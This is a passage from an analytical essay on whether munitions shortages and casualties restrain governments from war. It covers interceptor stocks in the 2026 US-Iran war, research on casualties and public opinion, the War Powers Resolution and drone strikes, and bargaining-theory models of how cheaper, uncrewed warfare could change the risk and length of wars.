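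The view that the war ended because the interceptors were running out is an inference from these figures. At the June rate of about 12 a day, the remaining 380 or so THAAD interceptors would have lasted another month. Israel also had its own interceptors, but it keeps the size of those stocks secret. Iran's salvos shrank during the war too, but Israel had destroyed many of Iran's launchers and Iran may have been saving missiles, so we cannot tell from the smaller salvos how close it was to running out. The ceasefire came two days after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which gave Washington and Israel an achievement to point to.

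The next war used far more. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and fought for 39 days before a ceasefire on 8 April. A week into the war, the analyst Kelly Grieco told Army Times (2026) that firing at the rate of the previous June would use up half of all American interceptors in four to five weeks. According to Fox News, CSIS later estimated that American forces had fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors during the war, more than half the pre-war stock, along with more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Pentagon had bought an average of nearly 270 of the newest Patriots a year over the previous decade, so the war used four or five years' purchases.

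Even so, the stocks probably did not force the April ceasefire. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* judged that the United States still had enough munitions for any plausible scenario against Iran, and that the danger lay in a war in the western Pacific. These numbers are all estimates because the real inventories are secret. For example, subtracting 150 from the 534 THAAD interceptors delivered leaves 384, but CSIS put the stock at 452 when the 2026 war began.

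### The pause of July 2026

The clearest evidence that munitions affected a decision comes from July 2026. The ceasefire had collapsed early that month, and American forces had bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz for 13 nights in a row. The military had also prepared a much larger campaign of 10 to 14 days against Iran's missile launchers, command posts and navy. President Trump called off the larger campaign on 24 July. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the stock by then at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors.

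Alhurra's *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down* (2026) gives the fullest account of the decision. At a White House meeting that Friday, Vice President JD Vance and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that fighting on at the same pace could use up interceptors needed for a war with China or Russia. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, argued that a larger attack on Iran's launchers would save interceptors in the long run. Cooper did recommend ending the nightly strikes, but his reason was that they had hit most of their targets, two sources told Axios (*Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, 2026). He thought the only military step worth taking next was a return to major combat.

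A calculation with round numbers shows what Caine and Cooper disagreed about. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 interceptors, Iran fires 20 missiles a day, and each missile takes two interceptors. The stock lasts 25 days. Now suppose a large offensive provokes Iran into firing 40 a day for five days, which uses 400 interceptors. If the offensive then cuts Iran's fire to five missiles a day, the remaining 600 last another 60 days. If it cuts the fire only to 15 a day, they last another 20 days, and the stock runs out on day 25, just as it would have without the offensive. Low stocks were therefore a reason to escalate only if the strikes would destroy enough launchers; otherwise they were a reason for restraint.

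The defenders can also stretch their stocks by letting some missiles through. American commanders chose not to intercept some that were off course or unlikely to hit their forces, according to an NBC News report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW*. Ignoring a quarter of the missiles would extend the 25 days to 33. The risk is misjudging where a missile will land. A week before the pause, an Iranian missile that got past the defences killed three American service members in Jordan.

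Several news organisations have reported Caine's warning, always from anonymous sources, but how much it influenced Trump is much less clear. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a New York Times report that fear of depleting interceptors was one reason for the pause. Israel Hayom (2026) lists other reasons: few of Trump's advisers believed that air strikes would succeed without ground troops, and officials worried about the war spreading, relations with Gulf allies and damage to the world economy. PBS reported that Trump himself said he wanted to give negotiations another chance. Saudi Arabia's crown prince also warned him against a large attack, although Alhurra dates that warning to Saturday, which would put it after the order to stop.

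Specialists have been cautious about how much the shortage influenced the decision. Mark Cancian, the retired Marine colonel behind the CSIS estimates, called munitions "an element of the decision" in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026), and said the United States could still return to full-scale war. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that nobody could know whether the shortage had been decisive. Some commentators have gone further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) repeats reports that the shortage "persuaded" Trump to call off the attack, and a commentary published within a week of the pause was titled *The Pause Over Iran Is a Supply Problem* (2026).

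Trump denied a shortage, but any president would have reason to hide one from an enemy. In private, he demanded that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explain why the president had apparently received misleading information about it, according to The Washington Post's *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (2026). In March, Hegseth had called the stocks "extremely strong" (Aris, *Vance, Caine warn Trump against Iran escalation as US pauses air strikes*, 2026). As with Shastri in 1965, a leader is restrained by what the generals say is left, which may not match what is in the depots.

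In September the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed the munitions shortfall. The war had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, two-thirds of it for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that the United States said it was still blockading Iranian ports. The shortage may have ruled out or postponed a larger American campaign, but it did not end the war.

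### When shortage restrains

In 1965 Pakistan had only days of ammunition left, no industry that could replace American shells, and no resupply from the United States, which had cut it off. The pressure to stop is much weaker when any of these conditions is missing. The armies of 1915 could not make enough shells either, but the stalemate meant they had a year to build the factories. Israel had little time in 1973, but the United States chose to resupply it. Iran lost its main supplier before its war with Iraq began, but found enough others to keep fighting for eight years.

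Munitions supply could restrain even the United States in 2026, though it had the world's largest arms industry and answered to no foreign patron. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and can take two years to make, so new production could add little during a war lasting weeks. The United States also wanted to keep much of its stock for a possible war with China. If a government has 1,000 interceptors and will not go below 800, it can use only 200, so it will face a shortage long before it runs out.

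The speed of production matters as much as its volume. Britain needed more than a year to make up its munitions shortage after 1914. Factories can replace many small drones in weeks, so a government relying on such weapons could make up a shortage even during a short war. Shortage would then be less likely to force a pause in the fighting, unless the enemy could destroy the factories or cut off their supply of parts.

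## Do casualties restrain governments? Statistics, polls and a legal test

A government cannot estimate how many soldiers' deaths its country will accept in the way it can count its interceptors and estimate when they will run out, because the number depends on what the war is for, how it is going and who is dying. Most research on this limit uses American opinion polls, so the findings may not apply to other countries. Dictatorships in particular may tolerate more deaths. Russia, for example, has kept fighting in Ukraine despite very heavy losses.

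### Deaths and public support

The political scientist John Mueller began this research in the early 1970s by comparing polls on the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support started high and fell with the logarithm of American casualties. Each time casualties grew tenfold, support dropped by about 15 percentage points, according to a passage of Mueller's that Miller (2007) quotes. If support is S₁ when casualties stand at C₁, then by the time they reach C₂ it is

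S₂ = S₁ − 15 × log₁₀(C₂ ÷ C₁)

Support falls by 15 points as casualties rise from 100 to 1,000, and by another 15 as they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. On average, each of the first 900 additional casualties therefore reduces support ten times as much as each of the next 9,000. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Mueller attributes this to reluctant supporters leaving early and more committed ones remaining.

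Taken literally, the formula implies that uncrewed forces would have a modest effect on public support. Halving casualties by using machines would keep support for the war about 4.5 points higher, and cutting them by nine-tenths would keep it 15 points higher. Either difference could still decide whether a majority backs the war.

Total casualties can only rise, so in the formula anything else that wears down support over time will look like an effect of casualties. The formula also leaves out the pace of losses. It predicts the same fall in support for two wars with 20,000 casualties each, even if one is adding 200 a month and the other 2,000. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalysed Mueller's data and found that recent casualties helped to explain opinion when losses were accelerating. In a later chapter, Gartner and Segura (2021) broke casualties down by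 date and by the soldiers' hometowns, which explained opinion better than the logarithm of the national total.

In the Iraq war, by contrast, total casualties explained the fall in support better than recent ones, both when the fighting was growing and when it was dying down, according to Bahador and Walker's analysis of more than 400 polls from the first six years, *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* Althaus (2014) judged that scholarship as a whole had moved towards the view that recent losses matter more. If so, a government could win back some support in the middle of a war by replacing frontline soldiers with robots, but if the total matters more, earlier deaths would continue to hold support down.

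There is no fixed number of deaths at which the public turns against a war. In *The Iraq Syndrome*, Mueller found that, relative to casualties, American support for the war in Iraq had fallen far more quickly than support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites polls in which 61 per cent of Americans called the Vietnam war a mistake in 1971, after more than 50,000 American deaths, and 59 per cent said the same of the Iraq war in 2006, after about 2,400.

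The public turned against the war with Iran after far fewer American deaths. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 18 American service members had died by late July 2026 and that the Trump administration had tried to revise the count. Smeltz and El Baz (2026) report in *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* that 68 per cent of Americans that month thought the war's costs had outweighed its benefits. The poll questions differ from those about Vietnam and Iraq, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

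Casualties can explain little of the Iran war's unpopularity, because it was unpopular from the start. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) notes that it lacked the initial support that American wars usually have. SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* (2026) describes a poll from early March, when seven service members had died in action. Most people called the number of American casualties unacceptable, yet opposition to the strikes had eased since they began. Party loyalty mattered a great deal. In July, 61 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats thought the war worthwhile, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). A government that spares its soldiers may therefore still face an unpopular war, and this war's unpopularity did not end it.

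### Expecting to win

In *Success Matters*, an article on Iraq published in the winter of 2005–06, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued instead that people will tolerate many deaths if they expect to win. They compared casualties with President George W. Bush's approval ratings in three phases of the war. Deaths lowered his approval during the insurgency that followed the invasion, but not during the invasion itself or after the Americans handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. In their own surveys, people who thought the war was right and winnable said they would accept more deaths, and the expectation of success had the larger effect.

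Critics objected that the three phases were artificial and that the result depended on where the authors divided them. The surveys also leave it unclear whether expecting success causes support. People may tell pollsters that a war will succeed because they already support it, and mounting deaths may persuade people that it is failing. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) used rare surveys about the chances of victory from the Korean and Vietnam wars, and found that the prospect of winning affected support in those wars too.

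Many people also know little about the toll. In 2004 Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, asked Americans how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq and told some of those who guessed wrong the correct figure. Learning it made no clear difference to their support for the war. Berinsky concluded that most people take their view from politicians they trust. Newspapers may contribute to the ignorance. Althaus compared their coverage of five wars over a century and found that they consistently tended to play down the human costs.

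If expected success matters as much to public support as Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler thought, a government could lose support because its robots keep losing battles, even if none of its soldiers die. It might also keep support while soldiers die alongside the robots, provided the robots are winning.

### What predicts how long a war lasts

Polls measure what people think of a war, which may have little to do with when it ends. *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) studies the length of wars directly, using hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a war still going on will end in the next period. If that chance is a constant 10 per cent a month, wars last ten months on average, and halving it to 5 per cent doubles the average to twenty.

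Bennett and Stam found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities did more to determine a war's length than the type of government on either side. Mobilisation and strategic surprise had little effect on average. The results show the factors' relative importance, but not what percentage of a war's length each accounts for. They also provide little evidence about casualties, because Bennett and Stam built the model to predict a war's length from conditions at the outset and so left out losses that accumulated during the fighting.

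The model was also less accurate than the 1996 article reported. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* corrected the article's errors, and the model still predicted significantly better than a naive guess. In the model, wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, tend to last longer than wars of rapid manoeuvre. If drones make manoeuvre harder, they could lengthen a war even while they save lives.

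Later studies looked at what happens once the fighting has started. Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) analysed 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991. Wars lasted longer when the two sides were more uncertain about their relative strength, and the state that started a war tended to do worse the longer it went on. Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) used data on when the deaths in each war occurred, and found that a settlement became more likely after more extensive fighting. This fits the idea that losses push governments towards peace. But heavy fighting also shows each side how strong the other is, and governments may settle partly because of what they learn.

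In a 1998 article, Bennett and Stam found that as a war dragged on, democracies became more willing than dictatorships to accept a draw or defeat, so the type of government may affect how a war ends more than how long it lasts. Public opinion can also keep a war going. Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that when two states have fought before, their leaders' supporters want victory more strongly and will accept fewer compromises.

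### Who bears the cost

Researchers have used conscription to test whether people oppose wars that might put them at personal risk. The best evidence comes from the American draft lottery of 1969, which randomly set the order of call-up by date of birth. Young men with low numbers should therefore have differed from those with high numbers only in their risk of going to Vietnam. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker followed men who had taken college-preparatory courses at school. Those with low numbers became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic.

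Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found a similar effect in a survey experiment published the same year. Americans were less willing to support a hypothetical war if it required a draft, and the effect was larger among people with more at stake. Joseph Vasquez (2005) found that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties in military disputes than democracies with volunteer armies, which suggests that leaders with conscript armies were more careful.

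Conscription does not make governments peaceful, though. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003) found that countries with conscript armies got into more military disputes than countries with volunteer armies. A draft also gives a government a large supply of soldiers, and countries with dangerous neighbours are more likely to have a draft. Mueller observed that support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq fell as casualties rose, whether the dead were draftees, volunteers or reservists. With a volunteer army, the public probably has less personal stake in a war but still cares about the dead.

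In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley took the argument further, claiming that voters in a democracy will support more military spending and more use of force when weapons replace soldiers, because the burden of war then shifts from the people who would have to fight to the people who pay most of the tax. He also argued that this effect grows with inequality.

Suppose five voters earn 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180, a total of 300, and all pay tax at the same rate. The middle voter earns 30 and so pays 10 per cent of any tax bill. If all five face the same risk of military service, the middle voter bears 20 per cent of the human losses. Suppose the voters would value the human losses from a war fought by soldiers at 60 in money. The middle voter's share is 12. If machines could fight the same war for 60 in taxes, that share would fall to 6, and if the machines cost 100 it would be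 10. The middle voter would therefore prefer machines even at 100, although the total burden on the country would be far greater. The richest voter, who pays 60 per cent of the tax, would much rather send soldiers.

Caverley supported the argument by comparing how heavily countries equip their armed forces and by examining historical cases, including Vietnam. Caverley thought President Lyndon Johnson's government had understood the drawbacks of relying on firepower there and chosen it anyway, because voters would rather spend money than lose lives. Critics of the American army have long blamed that reliance on the habits of its generals.

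The theory holds only if voters notice who pays for a war. Governments often borrow to fight, which hides the cost from rich and poor alike. In survey experiments, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people supported a war less when they had to pay a tax for it. Relying on costly weapons and losing few soldiers also doesn't guarantee public support. The Iran war was fought with expensive missiles and aircraft and killed few Americans, but most Americans still opposed it. Caverley's claim is comparative, however, and he would expect even less support for the same war if it had needed a large army on the ground.

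### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that leaders decide whether to continue a war partly by what will happen to them if they lose. A democratic leader who loses a war usually only loses office. A dictator with a strong police force can often stay in power after a modest defeat. Rulers of regimes in between, which repress some opponents but cannot silence them all, may face exile, prison or death after even a small defeat.

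Suppose a leader can accept a modest defeat now or fight on with a probability q of winning. He counts losing office as a loss of 1 and losing his life or liberty as a loss of 10. If he would lose only office by settling, but his life or liberty after a disastrous defeat, he should fight on only if (1 − q) × 10 is less than 1, which means a chance of victory above 90 per cent. If he would also lose his life or liberty by settling, any chance of victory gives him a reason to fight on, even though this risks soldiers' lives.

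Goemans tested the argument by examining what happened to leaders after past wars and by studying the First World War in detail. In November 1914 Erich von Falkenhayn, the German army's chief, told the chancellor that Germany could not defeat all its enemies together. Goemans found that Germany expanded its war aims despite this warning, because its rulers believed that only large gains could compensate the population for its sacrifices and prevent a revolution. Defeat brought a revolution in 1918, and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands.

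The deaths in this case made the war harder to end, because with each one the rulers thought they owed their people a greater victory. A government that fought mainly with machines would have fewer deaths to justify and might find it easier to persuade its people to accept a compromise. But a leader who expects prison or death after a defeat would still have reason to fight on, and with machines would need fewer people willing to keep fighting.

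### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Casualties can also limit war through the law. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends American forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours and to withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Congress did not define "hostilities".

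The United States and its allies began bombing Libya in March 2011 to stop Muammar Gaddafi's forces from attacking civilians. NATO took over command, and American forces then mainly supplied intelligence and refuelled aircraft, though they also struck air defences and fired missiles from Predator drones. Congress had not authorised the operation by the 60th day, 20 May, but President Barack Obama continued it.

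The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended the decision before a Senate committee in June. He argued in *Libya and War Powers* (2011) that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. There were no American ground troops or casualties, and no exchanges of fire with Libyan forces. He cited a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had defined hostilities as American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. He added that earlier presidents had gone further. The Reagan administration had denied that the marines in Lebanon were in hostilities even after several had died in attacks.

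Koh argued from the law's purpose. He said that the Congress of 1973, with Vietnam in mind, had mainly wanted to protect American troops and to stop presidents from drawing them into a war that Congress could not then end. An operation without ground troops carried much less of that danger. He said that a change in any of the four factors might have changed the conclusion, and he did not claim that low risk was enough by itself. In written answers that Lawfare summarised, he accepted that Congress may, as a general matter, set a 60-day limit, so the dispute was over the definition of "hostilities".

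Koh's opponents had a good reply in the law's history. A House committee reported in 1973 that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because "hostilities" was somewhat broader, and that the word covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. Koh acknowledged in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011) that American forces in Libya were in an armed conflict for the purposes of international law. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh's case was weak on this point. Koh replied that the committee had not explained what it meant by either term.

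Past practice also counts against the idea that strikes from a safe distance fall outside the law. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* points out that presidents reported such strikes as hostilities both before and after Libya, including the cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. The Congress that passed the law in 1973 had been trying to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exempt air strikes. In 2011 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected Koh's reading and approved a text that expressly counted precision strikes by uncrewed aircraft as hostilities.

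Congress was divided. The Speaker of the House, John Boehner, said on 1 June that the administration had met the law's requirements, but later that month he told Obama that it would be violating the law unless it got authorisation or withdrew. The operation continued until Gaddafi's death that October.

The argument returned in a simpler form in 2025, when the United States began killing people on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. By 2 November it had made 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security. The 60-day limit expired the next day. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official argued that the strikes did not qualify because they were carried out mostly by uncrewed aircraft, too far away for the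 people on the boats to endanger any American. Low risk had been one of four factors in the argument about Libya, but here it was almost the entire argument, even though the administration also said that it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers.

The 2019 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* had predicted something similar. It argued that autonomous weapons could make the War Powers Resolution obsolete, since a president might never need to send any people. In 2020, however, Congress passed a resolution that treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities, FCNL (2026) notes, although President Trump vetoed it.

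Risk to soldiers does not make the deadline effective either. The 60 days for the war with Iran ran out on 1 May 2026, after 13 American deaths. The White House told Congress that the April ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, rather than arguing that the risk was low. Just Security (2026) disputes this claim because American military operations were continuing. In July, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). The deadline was already a weak limit before uncrewed weapons, which have given presidents another way to avoid it.

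### The wars that governments avoided

All the statistics on casualties come from wars that governments chose to fight, so they leave out the wars that governments avoided for fear of casualties. Suppose a government could fight 100 wars. It stays out of 80 because it expects more deaths than it will accept. It fights the other 20, and because it expected the losses, they rarely make it stop. A researcher who studied those 20 wars would conclude that casualties hardly restrain governments, although the fear of casualties had prevented 80. If machines then halved the expected deaths, the government would find some of the 80 acceptable, but the researcher could not tell how many from the record of the 20.

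Governments also change how they fight to keep losses down. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, President Bill Clinton ruled out a ground invasion at the start, and for much of the campaign pilots stayed high enough to avoid most air defences. The alliance flew more than 14,000 strike sorties in 78 days and lost nobody in combat. Casualties probably mattered so much that NATO chose a method that would avoid them, so the low toll is not evidence that they were unimportant to the decision. In *Bear Any Burden?* (2010), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that democracies in general suffer fewer deaths in war, partly because of the strategies they choose.

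Rwanda is probably the clearest case of fear of losses helping to keep a country out of a war. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and President Clinton soon announced a withdrawal from Somalia. Six months later, the United States declined to intervene against the genocide in Rwanda and pressed the UN to withdraw most of the peacekeepers already there. Officials had other reasons, including the lack of any large American interest in the country, but they were also thinking of Somalia. If the United States had had a force that could protect civilians without risking soldiers, it might have acted, and this weaker limit on war could have saved a great many lives.

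Leaders may also misjudge what the public will accept. In surveys in 1998 and 1999, Feaver and Gelpi asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in a mission to stabilise a democratic government in Congo. Military officers gave an average of 284, civilian leaders 484 and the general public 6,861. A few very high answers could have raised the public's average, and people may accept more deaths in a survey than they would in a real war. Even so, the gap suggests that fear of casualties restrained leaders more than the public would have. If so, uncrewed forces could make governments readier to fight even if voters' attitudes stayed the same.

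## What bargaining theory predicts when war becomes cheaper

When a government becomes more willing to fight, its opponent may offer more to avoid war, so war does not necessarily follow. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard account of when such offers fail. Fearon starts by asking why states fight at all, since both sides lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce.

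### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs A c_A and costs B c_B, in the same units as the territory. A gets p − c_A from fighting on average, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. B gets 1 − p − c_B, so it will let A have at most p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division between

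p − c_A and p + c_B

to war. This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide.

With even odds and costs of 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B, A will accept 0.30 or more of the territory and B will concede up to 0.65. If the costs fall to 0.05 each, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. Both sides still prefer any division in that range to fighting, so if they know the odds and each other's costs, they have no reason to go to war. But lower costs change what they can demand. If A holds 0.35 of the territory today, it would not fight for more at the old costs, but at the new costs it would fight unless B gave up another 0.10.

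Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake. A war that costs a country $20 billion over territory worth $100 billion has a cost of 0.20. If the same war cost $5 billion, territory worth $25 billion would give the same ratio and be equally worth fighting over. Cheaper force can therefore make a threat of war believable in minor disputes.

In the model, the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thought they usually could, since governments can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. But nationalism has made territory harder to trade. If the only workable borders are a river that would give A 0.35 of the territory and a mountain range that would give it 0.60, both divisions lie within the wide range above, but neither lies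 within the narrow one.

The model also assumes that governments do not enjoy gambling. If they dislike it, some settlements are better for both sides than war, even when war costs nothing. Suppose each side values a share of the territory at the square root of that share. A costless war with even odds of winning all the territory or none is then worth 0.5 to each side, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the territory. Both would therefore prefer any division that gave each of them more than a quarter.

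### When the two sides disagree

Now suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.60, while B puts A's chances at 0.45. A will accept no less than 0.60 − c_A, and B will concede no more than 0.45 + c_B. They can settle only if their combined costs, c_A + c_B, are at least 0.15, the gap between their estimates.

| A's cost | B's cost | A accepts at least | B concedes at most | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
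| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | possible |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 | possible, but better for A |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | possible, but better for B |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | none |

The disagreement is the same in every row, but it prevents a settlement only in the last, where war has low costs for both sides. When the costs are high, governments can be quite wrong about each other and still agree on terms, a margin for error they lose as the costs fall.

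Two rational governments with the same information should not disagree about the odds, so Fearon asked why they do not share what they know. He answered that each has reasons to mislead the other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to do better if war comes. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, but it could not have proved its case without giving away its plans.

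Such disagreements may arise more often because wars are hard to predict, or because leaders believe their own propaganda, than because of secrets. If secrets were the main cause, Fearon pointed out, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from an enemy's firmness that their own chances of winning were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear case. New weapons that few armies have used on a large scale probably make wars harder to predict and propaganda easier to believe.

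Governments can also fight while agreeing about the odds, if one does not know what war would cost the other. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. If A demands d more than p, B will fight if its cost is below d, which has a probability of d/C. A's expected gain from the demand is

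d × (1 − d/C) − c_A × d/C

This is largest when d = (C − c_A)/2, so the chance of war is

(C − c_A) ÷ 2C

as long as c_A is smaller than C. If it is larger, A does not gamble at all.

With c_A at 0.20 and C at 0.40, the chance of war is 25 per cent. If only the cost to A, the country making the demands, falls to 0.05, the chance rises to 44 per cent, because A has less to lose from war and so demands more. If only B's costs fall, so that C is 0.10, A makes no risky demand and the chance drops to zero. If both countries' costs fall to a quarter of what they were, the chance stays at 25 per cent. Fearon proved more generally that the risk of war is always above zero if A's own cost is small enough.

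*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular crisis turns violent. Bargaining theory therefore cannot be used to predict which dispute will end in war.

### What fighting reveals

Fighting gives governments some of the information they lacked before the war. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which the two sides exchange offers between battles. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that A would win 70 per cent of battles against a weak B but 40 per cent against a strong one. If A loses three of the first four battles, it should raise its estimate of the chance that B is strong from 50 to 82 per cent, and settle for less. Fighting stops providing useful information once the two sides' expectations are close enough.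 A war can end before either side expects to lose it, because the two sides need only agree on how likely each outcome is.

Governments also learn from each other's offers. A government that turns down a reasonable offer and fights on seems strong, because a weak one would find another month of war harder to bear. Slantchev thought that force was convincing because it showed a willingness to suffer losses. If so, an enemy learns less about a government's resolve when that government loses little by fighting. Gartzke (2019) applies this point to machines in *Blood and robots*. Slantchev also concluded that greater uncertainty makes wars longer, and his later statistics supported this.

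In 2006 Slantchev published a correction after a reader's question exposed a mistake in the main proof. In the original, a moderately strong opponent made an acceptable offer early, while a very strong one held out. The correction shows that a moderately strong opponent may also prefer to hold out if it is patient enough. The basic idea that wars end through learning does not depend on this proof, since Slantchev had already noted that other models lead to the same idea. But the correction suggests that patient governments reveal their strength more slowly than the original article implied.

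The risk of war depends greatly on whether governments are unsure about each other's costs or each other's strength. Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty in a model where each side risks military collapse as the war goes on. When the sides are unsure about costs, they avoid war if they can exchange offers quickly, but uncertainty about strength can lead to fighting.

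Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, calculated how long that fighting could last. In their main example, a government makes one offer a month to a rebel group, and a fight to the finish would take a year on average. If the government is unsure only about the rebels' costs, a war lasts two months on average and three at most. With daily offers, it lasts three days at most. If the government is also unsure whether the rebels have a 51 or 49 per cent chance of winning a fight to the finish, the average rises to more than four months and the maximum to nine. Daily offers then reduce these figures only to about three and seven months.

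The difference comes from what the government learns when the rebels accept an offer. A government that is unsure only about the rebels' costs will soon improve a rejected offer, because each day of fighting hurts both sides. The rebels know this and wait, so the government makes the larger offer almost at once. If the government is instead unsure about the rebels' strength, it learns from their acceptance of a generous offer that they are weak, and wishes it had kept fighting. It therefore raises its offers slowly, or stops making serious ones. The single-demand example above, with its 25 and 44 per cent chances of war, therefore probably exaggerates the danger from uncertainty about costs where governments can keep talking.

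Cheaper fighting lengthens these wars, though not in proportion. When the government's initial doubts are large enough and it can make offers very frequently, Fearon and Jin's formula for the longest possible war is

T = ln(1/R) ÷ (ρ + λ)

Here ρ is the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future, and λ is the yearly rate at which the government would defeat a weak group. R is the gain from settling with a weak group, divided by the difference between what a strong and a weak group would accept. Suppose ρ is 5 per cent, a weak group would last three years on average, and the government could never defeat a strong one. If fighting costs the two sides a combined 20 per cent of the prize each year, split evenly, R is 0.075 and the longest possible war is 6.8 years. Halving the cost to 10 per cent lowers R to 0.033 and raises the limit to 8.9 years, an increase of less than a third.

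Many wars go on for months or years without a serious offer from anyone. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, explains this by arguing that accepting an offer is dangerous. A rebel group that accepts modest terms shows that it might accept worse ones, and a government that is free to change the terms will then do so. The government therefore learns about the rebels by fighting them. If they survive long enough, it suddenly makes an offer that even a strong group would accept. Mastro and Siegel (2023) find a similar danger in offering to talk, since an enemy may take the offer as a sign that the other side cannot keep fighting, and escalate. They distinguish this ability to keep fighting from resolve, because a government may be determined to continue but lack the means. Better supply might therefore shorten a war by making it safer for a government to propose talks.

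### Promises that neither side can trust

A commitment problem can keep two countries fighting even when they know everything about each other. The simplest case is an advantage in striking first. Suppose A would win with probability 0.60 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A settlement must give A at least 0.60 − c_A to keep it from attacking, and no more than 0.45 + c_B to keep B from attacking. The numbers are the same as in the table above, so peace is possible at costs of 0.20 and 0.15 and impossible at 0.05 each. Here, though, the two sides agree on the odds, so more information would not help.

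Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Europe's great powers had the same weapons for years before July 1914 and stayed at peace. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power over time creates the same difficulty. A declining country may attack now because it fears the terms that it will have to accept later. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent this year and will be 50 per cent from next year on, and that both countries value a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain today. A can offer B the whole territory this year, but it cannot bind itself to be generous afterwards. In Fearon's model, B attacks if

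0.9 × 0.50 − 0.40 > c_B × (1 − 0.9)²

The left side is 0.05 and the right side is a hundredth of c_B, so B attacks if it would lose less from the war than five years' benefit from the entire territory. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie the other commitment problems, including those over first strikes and strategic territory. A country that gets uncrewed forces a few years before its rival could face the same choice as B, since it knows its lead will not last.

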